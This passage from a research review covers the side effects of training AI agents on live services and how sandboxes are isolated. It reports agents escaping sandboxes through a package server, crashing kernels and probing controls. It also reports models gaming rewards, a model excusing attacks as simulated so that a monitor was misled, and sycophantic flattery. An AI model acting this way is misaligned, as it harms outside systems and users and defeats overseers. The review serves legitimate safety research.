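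In October, AISI published a further investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again often decided that its targets were simulated people, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results. In an accompanying article, AISI (2026) concludes that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

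Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with quite different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were online by accident, and AISI's was online by choice. Martin said they all lacked monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." His criticism fits Anthropic's case best, since the company already had logs of several months of damage. Monitoring would have saved the 15 systems only if it could also block the upload.

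### What an evaluation can reveal about training

The Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened in evaluations, which did not change the models' weights, so they left nothing there for regrading or rollback to remove. They therefore cannot show that training rewards such behaviour, how common it is in training, or whether corrected scores would reduce it. The models had also been told to attack something, which most training tasks do not involve.

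These incidents are still good evidence about consequences. Deleting an account or publishing a package is just as hard to undo whether or not the software later uses the episode's score. Training can also involve far more episodes, so even a rare behaviour could have many chances to cause damage.

Anthropic looked for a link between the two and found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and excused them because the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in faulty tasks on imitation websites and applications, where the intended solution was unavailable. The model's actions included guessing passwords and resetting other users' data. It was right that the sites were fake, so a reset could repair everything, but the same actions on live sites would have affected real accounts.

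Training did not obviously encourage this. On the kinds of task where Anthropic measured it most closely, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

Experiments that deliberately change training provide better evidence. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks that taught appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, none of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit its rewards did so in 38% of runs. Rewarding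 exploits can evidently make this kind of attack more likely, at least when the training is designed to encourage exploits.

The package incident also shows a risk of regrading old episodes with an AI reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A grader that accepts the same claim would leave the original score in place, no matter how long the designer keeps the logs.

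The table compares these cases with the intrusion OpenAI reported. Only the ROME case occurred during training, and it has the least published detail.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and when | What the owners could restore | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, training | Computing time went to mining, and a connection opened to an outside machine | Alibaba Cloud's firewall; delay unknown | Sandboxes | Computing time, and any data that left |
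| OpenAI, evaluation | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems and copied private data | Hugging Face, within about a week; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Machines and credentials | Secrecy of the copied data, and staff time |
| Opus 4.7, evaluation | Agents copied and changed a company's records and deleted an account | Anthropic's review, up to three months later | Records and the account, given a backup | Secrecy of the users' data |
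| Mythos 5 package, evaluation | Harmful code ran on 15 systems | PyPI removed it within about an hour; Anthropic's review found the cause up to three months later | The registry, the machines and the credentials | Executions that had already happened, and secrecy of the data |
| Anthropic's research model, evaluation | The agent scanned about 9,000 systems and entered one company's application | Anthropic's review, up to three months later | The application, by removing the script | Secrecy of the downloaded files |
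| Early Opus 4.6, evaluation | The agent changed settings on an outside machine and read private information | Anthropic, about seven months later | Settings and credentials | One person's privacy |
| AISI, evaluation | Agents created fake accounts, messages and a malicious code proposal | AISI's security team, about three days after the activity began | GitHub pages, with GitHub's help | The time and attention of the people they contacted |

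## Evidence from training on live users and live services

Most of the agents that damaged outside systems either were supposed to stay inside a sandbox or were taking tests that did not change their weights. But some developers deliberately train models on real people and websites. The reward then depends on a customer's reaction or a website's response, so the designer cannot hold the action back until after scoring.

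### Training on a code editor's users

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its own coding model, Composer, on customers' sessions. Cursor puts a version of the model into service, records how users respond and converts those responses into rewards. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, updates the weights and tests the new version, releasing it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can receive several versions in a day.

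Cursor found modest gains when it compared versions on live traffic. Its measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also found two exploits. In one, it learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid call and Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the model succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns no reward or penalty, so training favours the invalid call. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

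The second exploit was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop the rate of editing from collapsing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get something done and each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". Their two examples give this only limited support, because in both Composer avoided a penalty rather than earning a reward. A broken call may well have annoyed the user, but Cursor's software discarded that example.

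Neither fix helped the customers who had already received broken calls or unnecessary questions, and Jackson and colleagues describe no remedy for them. Most of these customers probably lost a few minutes each, but bad code could affect a customer for longer. The post mentions that models can learn to split code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity measure. If a customer accepted code like that, it would stay in the project after Cursor corrected the reward, until the customer removed it.

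Rescoring old sessions would also be less useful here than in an ordinary training run. Cursor tries to train only on sessions from the current version of the model or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising. A corrected reward therefore applies mainly to new sessions with new customers. Feedback may also take longer to arrive in future. Composer usually gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before a user checks the result.

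### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

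This feedback loop was slower than Cursor's, and OpenAI had time to test the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged the model to seek.

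The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a message of 29 April from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. Some people therefore had the flattering version for about five days. Neowin says ChatGPT had 500 million active users, though not all of them would have used it in those days.

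The rollback gave users the earlier model for their next conversations, but it could not undo what anyone had already done on the flattering model's advice. OpenAI lists improvements to its testing and release process but no step to reach people who had received bad answers, and nobody knows how many people acted on those answers.

These conversations would also be hard to regrade. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds, while the results of advice about a job or a marriage may take months to appear. A later grader could recognise flattery in the transcript, but it would usually have no record of what the user did next.

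### Fees, blocks and traffic

Agents that learn to search the web use somebody's service with every search, though they seem much safer because most of their actions only read information. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) prices a query at half a cent, based on Google's rates, and identifies search as the dominant cost of its agents.

That price adds up over a training run. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the roughly 64,000 queries in one run would cost $586.70 through a commercial service that returns Google results. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and three searches per attempt, and prices the resulting 720,000 calls at over $500. The same calls would cost $3,600 at half a cent each, so the total depends heavily on the supplier.

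In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate the search fees for three published agents at over $360, $2,918 and $4,300. Their own trial of live training cost about $350 for 50 steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They also warn that the bursts of calls can hit rate limits or make requests fail. These sums matter more to a university group than to a large AI company, for which they are trivial, but neither can recover the money if the grader turns out to have been wrong.

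The traffic arrives in bursts because methods such as GRPO run many attempts at once. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains on 256 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 episodes, and each episode can make up to ten tool calls. The team needed 50 servers to handle the requests. Suppliers imposed limits such as 200 requests per second, and some websites returned irrelevant content or nothing when crawled. The team retried failed requests and reused search results for up to seven days. Reusing results reduces the load on the search engine, but retrying a blocked request adds to the traffic the website was trying to limit.

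In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a browser on live websites. The agent made about 54,000 attempts at some 2,200 tasks, roughly 25 per task. Some sites detected and blocked it. The training software retried failed page loads and recorded whether each failure came from the website or the agent. The paper reports figures only for the trainers' side, including $545.50 per run for an AI model to judge the results. Data on how the training affected the websites would have to come from their owners.

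The same experiments include a reward exploit on live sites. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge, training rewards rose, but success on a separate test fell well below that of agents trained with better judges. A better judge could rescore the logged attempts, but the websites had already served the pages. The training software also drops any group of attempts that all received the same reward, which removes many of the failures caused by blocked or broken sites, but only after the agent has visited them.

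*ZeroSearch* gives an example of an exploit that regrading could handle almost completely. In early experiments, the reward checked for the correct answer, and the model learned to write very long answers that were more likely to contain it. Sun and colleagues switched to a score that penalises extra words:

score = 2 × (words shared with the correct answer) / (words in the model's answer + words in the correct answer).

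If the correct answer is two words long, a 20-word reply that contains both words scores 4/22, or about 0.18, under the new formula, and an exact reply scores 1. A designer could regrade every logged answer this way. Only the search fees and the traffic would remain afterward, and the agent would have caused most of those by searching honestly.

### The argument over live training

Zheng and colleagues call training in the real web environment "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. They argue that using a stored collection of documents means assuming it contains the answer, whereas a real search may lead to pages that are outdated, irrelevant or missing. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but that simulating the programmer is much harder, and that a model trained on simulated users will learn from the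 simulation's mistakes.

Simulators make mistakes. In *ZeroSearch*, a language model invents the search results, and its prompt includes the correct answer to the question. One result that was meant to be useful lists Geraint Thomas as third in the 2018 Tour de France, which he won. Stored documents can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that old snapshots of Wikipedia often disagree with the answer key, so training can punish sound reasoning and reward a made-up answer that happens to match.

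Agents also sometimes notice that their surroundings are fake, according to Federico Cassano of Cursor in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, and he says training environments therefore need to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible. The concern is serious, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless actions because it thought its setting was simulated. But this is a reason to build a more convincing copy, which does not have to be connected to anything real.

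Verma (2026) states the opposing view most clearly, in the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma writes that an agent whose actions have real side effects must train on a sandboxed copy, a mock back end or a dry run, "never against the live system". Reinforcement learning makes an agent explore, including in ways the designer did not expect. If the agent can reach a real submit or delete button, it may press it ten thousand times overnight. This number is plausible, since three training steps of the size used by Zheng and colleagues contain 12,288 episodes.

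Verma allows the agent to contact live systems only after training, limits what it can do and how often, and requires a person to confirm risky actions. The handbook also warns against graders that check only whether a form was submitted, because the agent will learn to submit forms with the wrong contents. Resetting a sandbox removes those forms, but on a live site somebody has to find and cancel them.

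Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the sources consider different agents. Zheng and colleagues defend letting an agent read live search results, which Verma's rule does not forbid. Cursor's method conflicts with the rule because Composer edits files and runs commands on customers' computers while it is still being trained. Cursor's main protection is that a customer is usually watching, and that protection will weaken as agents work alone for longer.

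### Scores on the same tests

Several papers test agents on the live web after training some of them without it. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Source and test | Trained without live search | Trained with live search | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, average of seven question sets | 34.47 | 32.81 | The simulator made results worse over time |
| Zhang and colleagues, GAIA | 42.72 | 38.83 | Training questions and their order |
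| Zhang and colleagues, xbench-DeepSearch | 49.00 | 32.00 | Training questions and their order |
| Zheng and colleagues, Bamboogle | 65.6 | 72.8 | The first agent searched only Wikipedia |
| Zhou and colleagues, GAIA | 51.5 | 47.6 | Training data and method |
| Zhou and colleagues, BrowseComp-ZH | 26.6 | 31.8 | Training data and method |

*ZeroSearch* offers the most controlled comparison of training with live and simulated search. A small model that scored 8.82 before training reached 32.81 with Google, and 30.47, 33.53 and 34.47 with simulators of increasing size, so only the smallest simulator did worse than Google. The best simulator was designed to return more useless results as training went on, which accounted for most of its lead. When Sun and colleagues kept the proportion of useless results fixed, the score fell to 32.59, almost the same as with Google. The best simulator cost $70.80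 to run, about an eighth of the Google fees.

*SearchGym* trains its agent on about 3,600 documents describing invented people and places, so the agent cannot answer from memory. The agent's lead on GAIA is only four questions out of 103, but its 17-point lead on xbench-DeepSearch is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues also include two versions of an earlier agent, ASearcher, one trained on local documents and one on the web. The web version scored higher on GAIA (38.83 to 26.21) but lower on xbench-DeepSearch (32 to 43), so live training had no consistent advantage even for the same agent.

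The result in favour of live training is weaker than it looks, because the rival agent's lower score may reflect where it could search during the test as much as how it had trained. Zheng and colleagues say that Bamboogle needs information from beyond Wikipedia, and they report that the rival agent restricted every query to Wikipedia.

Zhou and colleagues trained OffSeeker without any live reinforcement learning. It scored higher than WebExplorer, a live-trained agent of the same size, on three of six tests and lower on the other three. But OffSeeker learned from 33,000 recorded episodes in which other models had searched the real internet, so contact with live services still happened, but at an earlier stage. This is safer than live training because no agent was rewarded for new behaviour while it was online, and the designers could filter the recordings before using them.

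Recordings can also replace a live service during reinforcement learning. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a store of past tool results. When the agent makes a request, the software returns the result of the most similar stored request, or an error if none is similar enough. The resulting agent beat others that had trained with real tools, but those had learned from different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tools themselves.

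Training on live websites raised the average score of Yang and colleagues' browser agent from 52.0 to 68.4. But they did not train a matching agent on copies of the websites, so the gain does not show that live sites were necessary. For search, the comparisons suggest that a good simulator or store of recordings is enough for most of the training, with live services reserved for testing. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) does this, training on a fixed snapshot of the web and using live search only afterwards.

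The case for training on real users remains largely untested. Cursor's live comparison showed that Composer improved, but it did not include a version trained on simulated users. The search experiments don't provide that comparison either, and none of them involves an agent that buys things, sends messages or deletes records. Verma's rule for those agents rests on the harm a mistake could do, because none of these studies measured how much skill an agent would lose by training on a copy of a live service.

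## Measurements of disposable training environments

Training on copies of an environment takes a very large number of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology company Xiaomi on its language models, describes training steps with 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 episodes per update to the weights. An agent that runs commands needs a computer for each attempt, and the 16 computers for each task must start in the same state for the scores to be comparable.

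The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of running disposable training environments at scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of about 160 machines that serves around 3 million sandboxes a day. It has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once and can create more than 5,000 per second. A single training job may request 32,000.

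### Building a computer to throw away

Nobody could copy a full disk 5,000 times a second. DSec gives each agent what looks like its own disk while copying very little:

1. The software stacks several read-only layers. The base image at the bottom holds the operating system and languages such as Python. Above it come a workspace, with the task's code, and toolkits, such as the program that runs the agent.
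2. It adds an empty writable layer on top. When the agent changes a file, the system copies the original into this layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the system adds a marker that hides the original. Engineers call this copy-on-write.
3. The agent works. Its edits, installed packages and running programs persist from one command to the next.
4. If somebody wants to keep the result, the software takes a snapshot. An incremental disk snapshot saves only what has changed, and DSec can later restore it as a new sandbox.
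5. When the episode ends or its time limit passes, DSec stops the sandbox and frees its resources. The shared layers have not changed.

With this arrangement, eight agents could work on the orders database at once, and each would delete orders only from its own view. The next eight would start with the full database, so none of them could pass because of an earlier agent's deletions.

In *CUA-Sandbox*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much time and storage copy-on-write saves, using a 3.6 GB shop database. Creating a private version took 0.071 seconds and 0.11 MiB of extra storage with copy-on-write, compared with 5.476 seconds and 3.67 GiB without it. For a group of 16 attempts, the extra storage comes to less than 2 MiB instead of about 59 GiB, before any agent writes anything.

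Huang and colleagues timed whole batches of 8,192 containers, launched on ten machines from images of several gigabytes. When the software fetched image data only as programs read it, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when every image was already on the local disk. Downloading the full images first took over an hour. Most of that download was unnecessary, because programs in a sample of images read only 4% to 13% of the data. In another test, mounting the workspace as a read-only layer instead of unpacking it in every sandbox cut the total time from 79 minutes to 45.

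Disk snapshots do not save running programs, so DSec has a separate method for pausing an episode when its training job loses its processors. For a virtual machine, DSec saves the memory and disk, shuts it down and later resumes from the same point. Earlier versions of DeepSeek's training software instead logged commands and their results. After an interruption, the software reused the results of finished commands, because running them again could have repeated their side effects.

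A snapshot also preserves files that should not be on the disk. DeepSeek uses agents to build many of its training environments, and a builder may leave behind the reference answer, which every reset would then restore. DeepSeek therefore gives builders separate accounts and removes their leftovers before saving the snapshot. *MiMo-V2.6* describes the same problem in programming tasks, where building a project with the correct fix applied can leave traces of the fix in build logs, compiled files and caches outside the project's folder. Its developers delete these traces and any project history from after the task's starting point.

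### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. They differ in whether they share a kernel, the central program of an operating system, which controls memory, disks and network connections. A container is a group of programs to which the kernel shows only their own files and processes, and all the containers on a machine use the same kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that uses less memory and starts faster than a full one.

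DSec offers all three, and a fourth option that runs short scripts in existing containers. The software cleans up after each script on a "best-effort" basis. Reusing containers is quick, but anything the clean-up misses could reach the next script.

Several of DeepSeek's agents damaged the systems they ran on. One searched every file on its computer, including a special file that exposes kernel data, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine but ran the attack inside its own container and crashed the kernel that container used. A kernel crash stops every container that shares the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which should confine the crash to a single virtual machine.

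In a third case, agents had been searching the sandbox's internal logs for leaked answers, so DeepSeek blocked access to those files. An agent then tried to read a protected file under another name by using a low-level command that swaps the contents of two files. The attempted exploit corrupted the disk's records and forced the file system to shut down.

Virtual machines can also fail to contain an agent. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's research agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. The second then tried to reach the internet. Network controls outside the machine blocked that attempt, but the agent got around them through the package server.

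### What episodes can share

Giving every episode its own web server, database program and desktop uses a lot of memory, even if the disks share most of their data. Yan and colleagues argue that episodes need separate data but not always separate running programs. In CUA-Sandbox, episodes can share application code, programs that have already started, and base data that never changes. Each episode keeps its own databases, user files, login sessions, caches, search indexes and browser profiles.

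For a resource such as a database, let b be the shared base data and δᵢ the changes made in episode i. The agent sees

Vᵢ = b ⊕ δᵢ,

where ⊕ means laying the private changes over the base. If Wᵢ is everything that episode i can write to, then isolation requires

Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ = ∅ for every two different episodes i and j.

The equation is hard to satisfy because W has to include everything. When two agents use the same shop server and one adds a kettle to its basket, the server has to use that agent's database, session and cache. If the designer separates the databases but forgets the cache, the other agent may see a kettle it never added. CUA-Sandbox relies on a list of writable resources for each family of tasks. If the software cannot reliably tie a resource to one episode, that resource gets a private copy.

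Resetting a shared system can also mix old and new state, because old requests may still be running. CUA-Sandbox blocks new requests, waits for current ones to finish, prepares a clean state and then switches everything to it at once. In 100 stress trials, this procedure never mixed the two states, while switching immediately mixed them in all 100.

On WebArena, a set of imitation websites, memory per environment fell from 2,103 MiB to 464 MiB. With eight environments running at once, throughput rose 2.2-fold on WebArena and 3.1-fold on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. For visual web tasks, the main text reports a 6.2-fold gain, but the appendix figures for the same test imply a gain of about 4.3-fold.

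There is less evidence for isolation. The experiment on state outside the database used a task that only reads data, so it measured the overhead of keeping that state private but didn't test whether one agent's changes could reach another. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test isolation with more varied writes.

Agents performed at least as well in CUA-Sandbox as in ordinary containers. Success rates were higher in all 12 comparisons. The gain was about 0.4 to 4 points in 11 of them, and in the other, a model's score on desktop tasks rose from 24.4% to 34.4%. These results suggest that the software works, but they are weak evidence about leaks between episodes. A leak can raise scores, as it did when a refund left by one episode satisfied the test in another. Faster environments with fewer time-outs could also explain the gains. A direct test would have every episode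 write a unique marker everywhere it can, then check whether any other episode can read it.

### The most durable service

A sandbox is only as disposable as the most durable service it can write to. If an agent can write to several places, and their owners erase them at different times, then

longest possible lifetime of an effect = the longest lifetime of any place the agent can write to.

Half of DeepSeek's containers last less than 17.4 minutes. A note that an agent left on OpenAI's package server on 12 May could have survived for nearly eight weeks, until the rebuild in early July. An estimate of how long a side effect can last must also include places the agent reaches indirectly. If the agent can trick a server into contacting the internet, the side effect could last as long as anything on the internet.

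Agents that appear only to read from a cache can still leave a trace, because a cache stores the results of requests and some services store the requests too. In a hypothetical example that OpenAI modelled on behaviour it saw, an agent writes answers to test questions into a web address, and a shared index page saves the address for other agents to find. On the rebuilt package server in July, agents wrote messages in folder names. Blocking file uploads would not necessarily stop either method.

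A shared login makes clean-up harder, because many agents appear on the server as one user. With a temporary login for each episode, the server could give each agent a private area and erase it afterwards.

Changes on outside servers can also undermine a reset. Two sandboxes built from the same image a month apart will behave differently if each downloads the latest version of a package. For programming tasks, the newer version may contain the answer. DeepSeek's agents searched for reachable package servers, installed newer releases and used a service for downloading Go code to obtain solutions hosted on GitHub.

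When one of these routes is closed, agents often find another. *Avalon-M1* describes programming tasks in which agents could find the correct fix in the project's history. After the developers removed the later history, 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched the code or the fix from GitHub. These sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

DSec blocks network traffic by address, port and protocol. Its sample configuration allows PyPI but not npm, a similar registry for JavaScript. This kind of filter cannot block uploads to a server while allowing downloads from it. The filter in *Avalon-M1* can do this because it reads the path and method of each request, and it can also block only the package that contains the answer.

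### OpenAI's rules after the intrusion

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that agents may take over any single sandbox, service or machine. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual machines. Two separate controls, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, limit the code's network access. OpenAI is designing them so that neither the agents nor a compromised service can change them. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

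The rule about supporting services probably matters most. A second firewall helps if a flaw or a configuration error opens only one of the two. However, a second firewall with the same list of approved destinations would also have let the agents' traffic through, because the package server was on that list. OpenAI's new rules therefore ban indirect as well as direct internet access for high-risk work. Such work can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only when a task needs it.

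OpenAI also plans to have its models regularly attack its own research systems to look for flaws. This is a good idea, since such attacks might have exposed the flaws in the rebuilt package server.

### Faults found by watching agents

The best published data on faults in training environments comes from the *Avalon-M1* audit. The developers trained a model in 147 environments and examined the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many environments needed each kind of fix, and one environment can appear in several rows.

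| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages revealed the answer | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls or resource limits ended sessions | 49 |
| Grader scored repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| Agents raced on shared paths, counters or graders | 24 |
| Input that earned no grade ended the episode | 24 |
| Checks blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 |
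| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Work that should have been original ran or copied existing software | 15 |
| Agents could recover solutions from files, history or the network, or alter what the grader read | 14 |
| Poorly designed rewards | 11 |
| AI graders failed or gave no verdict | 11 |
| Agents stored tables of known answers | 2 |
| Unstable or badly ordered task lists | 3 |

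A race occurs when two programs use the same file at once and the result depends on which one accesses it first. In *Avalon-M1*, up to nine agents work on a task together and share files, so a race can happen within a single episode. Giving each episode its own sandbox would not prevent this kind of race. The fixes were locks and tools that only one agent can use at a time. A race between episodes requires something that both episodes can write to, such as a shared server or a poorly isolated cache.

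The developers found many of these kinds of fault in the records of episodes before they found them in code review. For example, one grader was supposed to run each submission inside a restricted area, but the program that created the area failed when started with administrator rights. The grader then silently ran the submission with access to all the sandbox's files. A reviewer reading the code would see a restriction, but the records showed a server, supposedly written in Rust, that only started another server written in Python.

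The audit led the developers to trust nothing inside the sandbox. The agents have administrator rights there, so they could alter the tools that look for tampering. The developers therefore keep reference answers and network rules on other machines. An outside server detects replaced files by comparing each file's change time with a list made at the start. Agents can falsify a file's modification time, but to falsify its change time they would need control of the clock, which they do not have.

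In 25 environments, agents probed the sandbox platform. For example, some tried to stop the program that controls the sandbox, and others moved system files. In one hacking exercise, 23 of 146 sessions included such attempts. Each probe listed in the report ended only the agent's own session, and the developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials. This is some of the only published evidence that a training sandbox withstood such attempts, though it covers only those detected in the audit.

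### When the sandbox gives the wrong score

A sandbox can also spoil training even when the agent does not misbehave. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training runs of a coding model in which training crashed or progressed very slowly. The developers worked hard to adjust the learning algorithm, and then an audit of early episodes found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

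The failures had two main causes. Large images filled the disks to about 95% of capacity at peak times, and the resulting delays made 6% to 7% of episodes time out. The software that set up the sandboxes also sometimes overwrote system settings that the grader needed, which led to wrong verdicts on another 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the overall failure rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

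Even a modest failure rate affects many comparisons in group-based training. If 16% of episodes fail independently, a group of eight has a 75% chance (1 − 0.84⁸) of containing at least one failure. At 2%, the chance is 15%. Real failures tend to cluster because a full disk affects many sandboxes at once. At the same failure rate, fewer groups would therefore contain a failure, but those groups would contain more of them.

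Regrading can correct a wrong verdict if the log shows the agent's finished work. It cannot repair an episode in which the sandbox stopped returning output, because the agent never had a fair chance. In the worst KAT-Coder cases, one fault left about the next 40 steps without output. The only remedy is to discard the episode and run it again.

The system in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents inside existing agent programs and automatically gives no weight to episodes that end in a time-out or a failed set-up. It excluded 2.4% of episodes with one agent program, 6.4% with another and 7.1% with a third.

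Discarding the scores of agents that reach the time limit is sensible, but it could create the same incentive as Cursor's early rule of discarding invalid tool calls. An agent that expects to fail could stall until the time limit to avoid a negative advantage. Du and colleagues do not report that this happened, and they keep the scores of agents that run out of turns or tokens, which limits the ways an agent could do this. The *Avalon-M1* developers rejected a similar rule for their graders because an agent could have broken a restriction on purpose to cancel its grade.

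To protect the score, *LEGO-RL* also gives each attempt a new sandbox. A separate program that the agent cannot modify controls its network access, and the software hides the project's history until grading. The image includes everything the tests need, so a change to an outside server cannot alter the result.

Before training, the *MiMo-V2.6* developers used an AI model, which they call a hack agent, to search their environments for leaked answers and other weaknesses. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until it could not find a working exploit in any environment. The agent found many exploit routes that the developers had not seen in training. However, a failed search does not rule out exploits that the agent missed, so the developers also audit episodes during training and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero.

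Some of their office tasks also include a check for unintended changes to unrelated files or databases. A reset would undo those changes, but the check gives the model an incentive to avoid them. That could reduce incidental damage, which regrading may miss.

### What isolation costs

Setting up a sandbox takes a small share of the time in long tasks. Across 3,699 training attempts in *LEGO-RL*, set-up took an average of 21.6 seconds out of 920, or 2.3%. The median was 7.7 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 275, so Du and colleagues let new attempts begin without waiting for a whole batch to finish. Set-up would take a much larger share of the time in tasks that last only a few seconds, which is presumably why DSec reuses containers for short scripts.

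Stronger isolation requires more hardware. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. At those densities, 380,000 sandboxes would need about 119 machines as containers and 475 as microVMs. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of sandbox do different work and neither density is a hard limit, but it suggests that a company that now relies on containers could need about four times as many machines under a rule like OpenAI's.

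Sharing read-only data recovers some of the difference. In a test by Huang and colleagues, peak memory use fell by 40% when microVMs shared one copy of the files they had read. This is much safer than sharing a writable cache because it does not give agents a new place to write.

Isolation can also make tasks less realistic or even impossible. OpenAI's trouble with the package server began with tasks that needed files the agents could not reach. *Avalon-M1* reduces this problem by letting the software download code and packages while it prepares the sandbox. It then applies stricter network rules and closes every old connection before the agent's first command. *MiMo-V2.6* replaces outside office software with local imitations that reproduce its operations and error messages, so an agent can change records without affecting anyone. The imitations will sometimes behave differently from the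 real software, as simulated search engines do.

### Containment or throughput

Most of these measurements concern speed, memory or the accuracy of scores. Huang and colleagues describe agents that crashed kernels and corrupted a disk, but their experiments measure only performance. They say their access controls are only a partial defence against destructive behaviour. A containment test would count the episodes that leave a lasting change outside their sandbox, with and without a particular control.

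| Source | What it measured | Evidence about containment |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Completion times, and disk, memory and processor use | Descriptions of incidents and controls |
| Yan and colleagues | Throughput, memory, storage and task success | 100 reset trials, but no test with varied writes |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Failures caused by the sandbox, before and after repairs | None; the failures concern the accuracy of scores |
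| Du and colleagues | Training gains, time per stage and excluded episodes | Network limits, mainly to protect the score |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Training gains and cost | Repeated searches for exploits, mostly leaked answers |
| *Avalon-M1* | Environments fixed, by type of fault | Probing in 25 environments, with no stolen credentials found |
| OpenAI | Agents' behaviour before and during the intrusion | New isolation rules, without results from testing them |

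## Experiments with transactional systems for agents' tool calls

Most published measurements of training sandboxes concern speed. Experiments with transactional systems come closer to measuring containment, because researchers count how many unwanted changes take effect. Nearly all of these experiments use models that have finished training, on the kind of work deployed agents do, so the results don't apply directly to training.

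### Checking a whole task before it commits

Cordon, the main example, holds an agent's file changes in a shadow copy and its outside actions in an outbox until a final check. It also tracks which results the agent used to produce later ones, so a summary of a secret file stays linked to that file even if it repeats none of the file's words.

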